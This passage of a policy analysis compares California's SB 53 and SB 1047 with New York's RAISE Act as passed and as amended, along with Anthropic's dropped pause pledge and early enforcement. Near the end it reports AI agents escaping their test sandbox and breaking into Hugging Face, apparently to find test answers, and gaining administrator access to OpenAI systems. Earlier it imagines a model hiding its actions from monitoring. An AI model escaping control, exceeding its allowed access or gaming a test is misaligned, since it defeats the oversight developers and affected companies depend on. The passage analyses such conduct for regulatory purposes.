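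As the report advised, SB 53 still protects whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, but it covers only a small group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September that outside red-teamers and auditors were no longer protected. Comparing the two texts shows that many ordinary employees lost protection too. For example, a product engineer might learn that her company is about to release a model that could help make a pathogen. If the release would violate SB 53, California's general whistleblower law protects her when she reports it. If the company's framework permits the release, there may be no violation to report, and SB 53's special protection does not cover her because assessing such risks is not her job.

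The enacted law turned the recommendation on adaptable thresholds into an advisory process. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, though only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. Business groups objected to giving that power to an official without technical expertise. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them.

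## How did New York's RAISE Act lose its ban on releasing unsafe models, and what remained?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's Assembly passed SB 53. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept the central prohibition of the vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, on condition that the legislature replace almost all of it with wording from SB 53.

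### The bill of June 2025

The text that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

The bill also covered models made by knowledge distillation if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would still have been exempt, because it would not have spent $100 million in all. The clause mainly stopped the largest developers from treating their own smaller models as exempt.

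Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, put it into practice and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity, and its tests for misuse, modification and loss of control. It also had to name the senior staff responsible. The attorney general could demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

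The bill then required a developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred it from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Deployment included using the model inside the company, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

"Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

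Like SB 1047's ban, the New York ban had no explicit test of the developer's care or knowledge. But the definition of critical harm partly addressed that objection. Harm caused by a criminal counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable result, and better design, security or protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

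The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. She could also ask a court to order a developer to obey the law. She could act before anyone was hurt, whereas SB 1047 reserved most of its fines for violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The New York bill was otherwise milder, with no shutdown requirement, no uncapped damages and no duties before training.

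Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The bill defined such incidents much as SB 1047 had, so an incident could qualify even if nobody was injured.

An earlier print of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, went further by requiring an annual independent audit and protecting employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. A company would have had to send the state a protocol before training its first large model. Protocols had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed them.

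All of this was gone from the print of 9 June, which both houses passed three days later, according to the dates in Plural's *S 6953* (2025). The attorney general would have had the power to stop a dangerous release but fewer ways to learn of one, because the bill no longer required an audit of the company or protected an engineer who warned her.

### The governor's terms

Under a long-standing agreement described in MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, New York lawmakers wait for the governor to request a bill they have passed before sending it. A governor who dislikes a bill can delay the request until the end of the year. Hochul did this with a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023, requesting and vetoing it that December. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December 2025, almost six months after it passed.

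Five days after the vote, the trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025), in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, argued that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and wrongly place liability on developers. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. That overstates her power, because she could only have sued, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. But few companies would have ignored her opinion when she could seek a $10 million penalty.

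Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing a complete rewrite of the bill that was nearly identical to SB 53, City & State (2025) reported. Legislators then won back some measures that went beyond California's law, according to the same report, which Route Fifty carried as *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

Governor Hochul signed the June text on 19 December. She wrote in her approval memo that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and that the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

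Her complaint had some basis. The bill left "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" undefined, and it lacked the four factors that SB 1047 had given courts for judging a developer's care. The legislature could have fixed this by adding those factors or letting an agency write detailed standards. Deleting the ban removed the vagueness only by removing the requirement itself, so "clarifications" is a poor description of the changes.

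Hochul used a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature passes a second bill in its next session to change the first on terms they have already agreed. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* calls the passage of these amendments a condition of her approval. The condition was political, since her signature made the June text law whether or not the legislature passed the amendments.

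Lawmakers introduced the amendment to the RAISE Act on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The June text was to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the June text was due to take effect. Unless another measure had postponed the act, New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was in force for just over a week, apparently with no practical effect.

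### What the amendment replaced

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, repealed the whole article that the June bill had created and replaced it with a new one.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Final act | Source of the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | California |
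| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | California |
| Harm addressed | Critical harm: 100 or more casualties, or $1 billion | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 casualties, or over $1 billion | California |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework, which the developer must follow | California, with small changes |
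| Appropriate safeguards | Required | No such duty | Deleted, as in California |
| Unreasonably risky deployment | Banned | No ban | Deleted, as in California |
| Information on tests | Detailed records that others could repeat | Published summaries | California |
| Report on each new model | None | Required | California |
| Risk from internal use | Covered by the ban | Confidential summaries every three months | California |
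| Incidents to report | Events showing increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have caused death or injury | California |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | June bill |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Court orders | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned | Deleted, as in California |

The final act is stricter than the June bill in a few places. It requires a public report on each new model, gives some duties to smaller frontier developers, uses a lower casualty threshold, and adds an explicit duty to comply with the published plan.

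Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release. The final act, like SB 53, prohibits such a release only if the developer's own framework prohibits it.

The final act kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but adopted the short list of reportable incidents from California's SB 53. The June bill would have required developers to report stolen model weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final act, as under SB 53, they don't have to report a theft that injures nobody.

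City & State attributes the proposal to use California's wording to Hochul. Ha (2025) wrote in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that she proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry had lobbied. The industry group Tech:NYC thanked her on the day she signed, and in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step against patchwork policy. None of these sources identifies a company that specifically asked for the ban to be removed. If Hochul wanted one standard for both states, she would have dropped the ban even without such a request, since SB 53 had none.

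The sponsors still presented the result as a victory. Gounardes's office announced in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the bill had passed "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". In the governor's statement, reposted by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Bores said New York now had "the strongest AI transparency law in the country". That is a fair claim about the final act, but the bill he steered through the Assembly in June would have done more than require transparency.

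### Summaries of the wrong version

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date, and some mix provisions from different versions. Part of the confusion began on 19 December, when Hochul announced penalties of $1 million and $3 million while the text she had signed still contained the old penalties.

AGORA's copy of the act is labeled "enacted" but contains the June text, including the ban. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a legal analysis, is presented as covering the final version but describes the safety and security protocol and the old definition of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual independent audit, which was not in the text that passed. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is a generally useful comparison, but it treats the audit and the employee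 protections as parts of the signed bill that the amendment removed, when the legislature had already removed both before the June vote.

The quickest way to tell the two versions of the RAISE Act apart is by their terms. The superseded text uses "large developer", "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", while the act that takes effect in January uses "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "frontier AI framework".

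### What New York added to California's law

The two states' frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* calls them identical. California asks a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, and New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten. The added phrase could matter because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a document that does not comply, and a vague document would be harder to defend in New York.

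The most obvious difference is the reporting deadline. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever comes first. Suppose an engineer finds logs on Monday morning showing that a model hid its actions from the company's monitoring while working for a customer, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk. The report is due on Thursday morning, even if the internal investigation takes another week. New York also adopted California's 24-hour warning rule for imminent danger, but the warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

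The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised information on incidents and any changes it recommends to the act.

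Large frontier developers must also register, a duty that California does not impose. Under section 1428, printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more, and many will have none. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

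The section gives the office no power to refuse a complete filing because a model is dangerous, so the filing requirement only resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general's separate penalties for breaking the transparency rules are larger: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, including repeat violations.

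Registered developers pay for the office through fees in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify what the shares are based on, such as revenue or the number of companies. The state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten developers split that sum equally, each would pay about $1 million.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no territorial limit. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that this limit may help New York's act survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. The limit will exempt few developers, because a chatbot that New Yorkers can use presumably operates partly in the state. The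 act also exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York and Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium.

SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowers, since the RAISE Act has no section on them. An employee in New York who reports a dangerous model has to rely on the state's other laws.

### Could the new office bring back what was lost?

Unlike the agencies that administer SB 53, the New York office can write binding rules. Section 1429, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets it adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

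Some of the lost disclosure duties could return this way. The office could require developers to send it their frameworks, which the section expressly mentions, perhaps in fuller versions than they publish. It could probably also ask for the detailed test results that the June bill made developers keep. A developer that refused might face the act's ordinary penalties, because they apply to any document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", which arguably includes one required by regulation.

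Near misses are a harder case because the office cannot add a harmless theft of weights to the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. It might instead require a separate report on such thefts as additional safety information. A company could object that the legislature deliberately limited incident reports to a short list, or that an office which "may consider" a requirement has no clear power to impose it. The second objection seems weak, since there would be little point in considering rules the office could never adopt.

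An audit requirement would be even harder to justify, because ordering a developer to hire an auditor goes beyond demanding information. The office could still make the developer disclose whether anyone had audited it.

The office almost certainly cannot restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases by regulation. A rule must implement some provision of the act, and no provision sets a maximum level of risk for a model. A court would also see that the legislature had enacted such a ban and then repealed it. For similar reasons, the office cannot raise the statute's maximum penalties or create the employee protections that the act lacks.

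On 21 September 2026, Hochul said that the state could also require measures such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could make developers disclose whether they have one, but making them build one would probably take a new law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that she planned to explore ways to build on the act in the following months.

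### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul named the new body the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September she announced that Marc Gilman would be its first full-time employee, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells compliance and security software. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the act. The state promised more hires but had not said how large the office would be.

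DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and told large frontier developers to register by 1 January. According to the National Law Review, it has issued guidance on the summaries of risk from internal use, and these are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The summary for January to March 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April, unless a company agrees on another schedule with the office.

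Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will also test advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Its reviews could expose a vague framework, but the act gives the centre no power to make a company improve it.

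By early December, DIGIT appears to have proposed no regulations under section 1429, so developers are using the statute and the department's guidance to prepare. No company was publicly known to have registered. Infobae reported that the state can act against companies that miss the deadline, but a spokesperson gave no details about how.

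## Which voluntary practices did each measure make mandatory?

The table shows what each measure required of the largest developers for ten safety practices. "Do" means the developer had to carry out the practice. "Report" means it had to tell the government about the practice, and "publish" means it had to tell the public. "Own plan" means the developer had to describe its approach in a published safety framework and then follow it. "With a legal minimum" means the legislature also set a standard for the plan.

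| Practice | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Report any results | Do | Own plan; publish summaries | Own plan, with a legal minimum | Own plan; publish summaries |
| Publishing a safety framework | Nothing | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Publishing model reports | Nothing | Report (yearly statement) | Publish | Nothing | Publish |
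| Protecting model weights | Report | Do | Own plan | Own plan, with a legal minimum | Own plan |
| Outside evaluation | Nothing | Do (yearly compliance audit); publish | Own plan; publish its extent | Nothing | Own plan; publish its extent |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Report in 72 hours | Report in 15 days | Report in 72 hours | Report in 72 hours |
| Assessing risk from internal use | Nothing | Do | Own plan; report summaries | Own plan, with a legal minimum | Own plan; report summaries |
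| Whistleblower channel | Nothing | Do | Do | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ability to shut a model down | Nothing | Do | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Halting when risk is too high | Nothing | Do | Own plan | Do | Own plan |

SB 1047 would have required seven of the ten practices outright. SB 53 covers six of those seven but requires only one outright, the whistleblower channel. It leaves the other five (testing, weight security, outside evaluation, internal-use assessment and halting) to the developer's own plan, and it drops the shutdown requirement. The amended RAISE Act also leaves those five to the developer's own plan.

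The companies had promised the White House that they would red-team their models and restrict access to the weights, but neither California nor New York directly required these practices. The only "do" entry in the SB 53 column is the whistleblower channel, which the companies had not promised in 2023 or 2024.

California's legislature explained this approach in SB 53's findings, writing that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding. Mandatory disclosure is a sensible remedy for uneven reporting, but a less obvious one for a developer that discloses everything and takes too few safety precautions.

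SB 53 improved on SB 1047's disclosure rules in one respect. It requires developers to publish a report with each new model, while SB 1047 would have required them to send the attorney general a yearly statement about each model's dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's final act is more prescriptive than the June 2025 bill about governance and mitigation in safety plans. The final act lists more subjects that developers must write about, but it sets no standard for what they write.

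### Testing, and describing tests

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report safety test results for models above a compute threshold, but it did not require them to run the tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen could truthfully have told the Commerce Department that it had no results. Biden left compulsory testing for later. In a passage on weapons risks, he gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways of regulating such models, including "requirements for safety evaluations" (Federal Register, 2023).

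Under SB 1047, the company could not have used the model, even internally, before assessing whether it could cause or enable a critical harm. A token test would probably not have been enough, because the bill called for a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to find out.

Under SB 53, whether a company must run a test depends on what it wrote in its framework. If it committed to a pathogen test for every new model, skipping the test is a violation. If it committed to tests "where warranted", it can decide that none was warranted and publish a very short summary.

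SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a document containing no protocols isn't a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore probably went too far when it argued in late 2025 that the law would let a company announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company would be much safer with a thin plan than an empty one, though, because the definition doesn't require the protocols to be good.

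New York's June bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), fell between these positions. It left the choice of tests to the developer but listed what they had to assess: whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software, and whether the model could evade control or help to create another dangerous model. The developer had to describe its testing procedure in detail and implement it, so a plan to test "where warranted" would have been hard to defend. The amendment removed the list of what the tests had to assess.

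### Protecting weights, and describing the protection

Executive Order 14110 required frontier AI developers to report their security measures to the Commerce Department. A company that let any of its 2,000 employees copy its model weights from a server could have satisfied that duty by accurately describing this poor security.

SB 1047 would have made weak security itself unlawful, beginning before a model was trained. New York's June bill let developers choose the security measures in their own protocols, but required those measures to reduce the risk even from "sophisticated actors".

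SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders. It does not specify which attackers these practices should be able to stop, a gap that Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* also identifies. If a company's framework limits access to employees who need it, storing the weights on an open server breaks the framework and therefore the law. If the company promises only "industry-standard security", the attorney general must first prove what the industry standard is.

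Wang and colleagues found that outsiders could not tell how most companies guarded their weights, so a mandatory description should still have some value. But outsiders may not learn much from it, since SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect their cybersecurity. Developers have good reason to redact them, because a precise account of the defences would also help a thief.

California could also learn about the server from a whistleblower. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident to include a theft of weights that causes only property damage, while the definition for incident reports requires death or injury. A security engineer who guards against such thefts therefore probably counts as a covered employee, and could report the broken access rule to the attorney general with legal protection.

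### Disclosing outside evaluation without requiring it

None of these measures would have forced a developer to let outsiders test its model. SB 1047 came closest by requiring a yearly audit. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, judged the company's internal controls and signed a report. The state could have fined an auditor who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly. But the audit concerned the company's compliance, so an auditor, without rerunning the company's pathogen tests, could have checked that the company ran them.

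SB 53 requires each large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to publish "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model. A developer can comply whether it gives an outside laboratory six weeks with a version of the model that never refuses a request, two days with the finished product, or no access at all, provided it reports accurately what it did and its own framework didn't promise more.

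The report lets readers distinguish the three developers, which their voluntary publications might not have done. But "extent" is vague, so the second developer might write that an independent laboratory "evaluated the model before release" without mentioning that the laboratory had two days. The attorney general could call that misleading, but she would first have to learn how long the laboratory had.

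Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore give outside testers early access without first publishing its report on the model.

### What a self-binding duty adds

For five of the ten practices, the strength of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act depends on the duty of companies to follow their own frameworks. A regulator who brings a deception case over a voluntary promise must show that the company misled people, whereas under the two state laws a company commits a violation by breaking its framework, even if nobody relied on the promise or was harmed.

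In California, the duty to follow the framework also strengthens the whistleblower rules. Failing to follow it is illegal, so a covered employee can report that a developer skipped a test the framework requires without having to show that the model is dangerous.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches testing and to comply with that description. Stanford Law School describes the law as "disclosure of intentions", which covers only the first duty.

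The duty is weak because the developer chooses its content and the state has no routine way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. A broken promise to limit access to a server could go unnoticed for years. The group also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. The company must act only if its framework commits it to do so.

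SB 1047 would also have required developers to follow their own safety protocols, but it limited what they could write by requiring reasonable care and specific wording. Each protocol would have had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model. A developer could have chosen a strict or moderately strict protocol, but a vague one would itself have been a violation.

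A developer may also change its framework. If it wants to do something the framework forbids, it can rewrite the rule first and then act lawfully, rather than break the rule and risk a penalty. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause illustrates such a change.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI also says that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

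On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 without the pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

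SB 53's requirements for this change depend on whether the pledge was part of the framework that Anthropic maintains under the law. Anthropic (2026) calls the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". If Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with SB 53, and the pledge was not in it, the law required only that Anthropic be honest about the risks and how it manages them.

If the pledge did belong to the legal framework, dropping it was surely a material change, and Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text with a justification. It published both on the first day. SB 53 does not require the justification to be a good one, and no official has to approve it. Anthropic could then have lawfully continued with a model that it would have had to stop under its old policy. SB 53 could therefore have required no more than an explanation for one of the most important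 changes to a safety policy since 2023.

SB 1047 would also have let a developer change its protocol, but the difference would have come at the next release. Suppose a developer drops a similar pledge, then finishes a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen. Its safeguards aren't ready, and a competitor is about to release a comparable model.

Under SB 1047, the developer could not have relied on its new protocol, because the ban on unreasonably risky releases would have applied whatever the protocol allowed. A court judging the developer's care would have compared the protocol with those of competitors. If no competitor had ever promised to pause, the lack of that promise alone would not have made the protocol inferior. Releasing the model with unfinished safeguards would have been much harder to defend.

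The developer might have answered that its competitor's model would soon give terrorists the same help. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible from sources other than covered models, so information available only from a competitor's covered model would not have qualified. The developer could still have argued that its release added little risk, and a court might have given that argument weight.

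SB 1047 would also have weakened Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge, which was that it did not want to stop alone while less careful companies continued. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases would have applied to those companies too, at least where California's courts could reach them. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic complained about the lack of effective regulation, but it could not solve this problem because it holds each company only to its own plan.

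Anthropic's old pledge was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it covered development, while SB 1047's ban did not apply to training. No measure in the table would have expressly required Anthropic to stop training.

### Does the duty reward vague plans?

A firm promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not, but how much this encourages vagueness depends on the cost of a violation. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million may be too small to make a large developer rewrite its plan. Lawyers might worry more about other lawsuits, because SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place and a person injured by a model could cite a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence. Raising the penalty would make companies take their frameworks more seriously, but it would also give them a stronger reason to promise less. A minimum standard for the plan, such as SB 1047's rule on specific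 wording, would avoid that trade-off.

The 2026 frameworks don't yet show whether fear of liability under SB 53 is making companies' plans vaguer, and nobody appears to have systematically compared frameworks from before and after the law took effect. Anthropic's dropped pledge is the clearest example of a weaker commitment, but it is poor evidence of this effect because Anthropic attributed the change to competition and made it in a policy it describes as voluntary.

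The policy's later history shows how easily a developer can rewrite its rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July, as many as Anthropic had issued between September 2023 and May 2025. Some of the changes added checks. Version 3.2 lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). A rule that made every change difficult would also have obstructed that improvement.

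Supporters of SB 53 reply that publicity will restrain companies. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, contrasts the law with the EU's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to an agency. It concedes that California's disclosures are "more high level", but argues that posting them publicly ensures greater accountability. This argument has some force because SB 53 prescribes the same ten subjects for every company, so a reader can compare two frameworks and see which company firmly commits to outside testing.

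Outsiders noticed Anthropic's change immediately. TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The criticism hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but this pressure did not lead the company to restore the pledge. The scrutiny cannot be credited to SB 53, because Anthropic had been publishing its policy voluntarily for more than two years.

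Comparison can also push standards down. TheZvi reports a question raised by Anthropic's decision: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Comparison may press a company with an unusually weak plan to improve it, but it also lets a company with an unusually strict plan see that its competitors have promised less. SB 1047 would not have removed this downward pressure, since it also compared developers with one another. But under SB 1047, a court could have treated competitors' plans as evidence and still ruled them all inadequate. Readers of SB 53 frameworks can reach the same conclusion, but they can't make a company act on it.

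## What has SB 53 changed since it took effect?

SB 53 has been in effect for eleven months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. So far, the law has revealed more about the limits of this checking than about the quality of the disclosures.

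### What developers have published

A framework from a company that had never published one would be better evidence of SB 53's effect than the total number of published frameworks. So would a promise that became more precise after breaking it became illegal. The largest developers were already publishing frameworks, as the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, so one that Anthropic or OpenAI posted in January 2026 would probably have existed anyway.

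Outsiders also have no list of the companies SB 53 covers, because California does not require large frontier developers to register, although New York will. A company's duties depend on its training runs and revenue, which a private company can keep secret. A reader who finds no framework on a developer's website may not know whether the developer is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one.

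Companies mostly decide how detailed their frameworks are, because no California agency can write binding rules on the subject. Singer and colleagues, however, describe the level of detail as one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, assesses nine AI companies twice a year. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in its latest index, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. This fits the worry that requiring companies to follow their own plans rewards modest plans. It is weak evidence that SB 53 caused these changes, because the index does not test compliance with the law and Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for dropping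 its pledge.

Early in 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework promised. OpenAI denied the allegation. SB 53 is supposed to let outsiders look for this kind of mismatch by comparing a company's framework with its report on a new model, without any inside information. Only the attorney general can sue over what they find, though, and a case would depend on exactly what the framework promised and when the promise applied.

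Legislators were not much better informed. At a hearing on 10 August, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her committee had warned in July 2025 that the bill would need third-party verification to meet its goals, but the final law didn't include it.

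### What reaches the state

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports through a secure online portal, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Developers use the portal to report critical safety incidents and submit periodic summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can also file confidential reports there.

The page repeats the statute's rule on quarterly summaries but does not explain what a good summary contains. New York's Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on the equivalent summaries, although the state's law does not yet apply.

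California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it won't name companies. Until then, outsiders can't judge the reporting portal by its results. Even a year with no incident reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies were ignoring the law.

The summaries of internal risk are also weak because SB 53 sets no minimum for the assessments behind them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that companies have an incentive to skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously if they must report only when they carry one out and no law sets a minimum. A developer that searches hard for internal risks therefore gives the state more to ask about than one that barely looks.

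### The Hugging Face attack and the four kinds of incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

SB 53 required OpenAI to report this only if it fit one of the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena ruled out three of them that month because they require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. They thought the remaining category might apply, but that its criteria probably weren't all met.

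The category for stolen or altered weights requires a death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have qualified even if the agents had copied their own weights to an outside server. The same is true of a separate incident in which, according to the state's later lawsuit, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

The agents' conduct is closer to the category for a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm has to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm here as limited.

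"Loss of control" is the most natural description of what happened, but that category of reportable incident too requires a death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, property damage would have been enough. OpenAI could still have argued that an intrusion into someone's servers is not property damage, but the state would have had a serious case for requiring a report.

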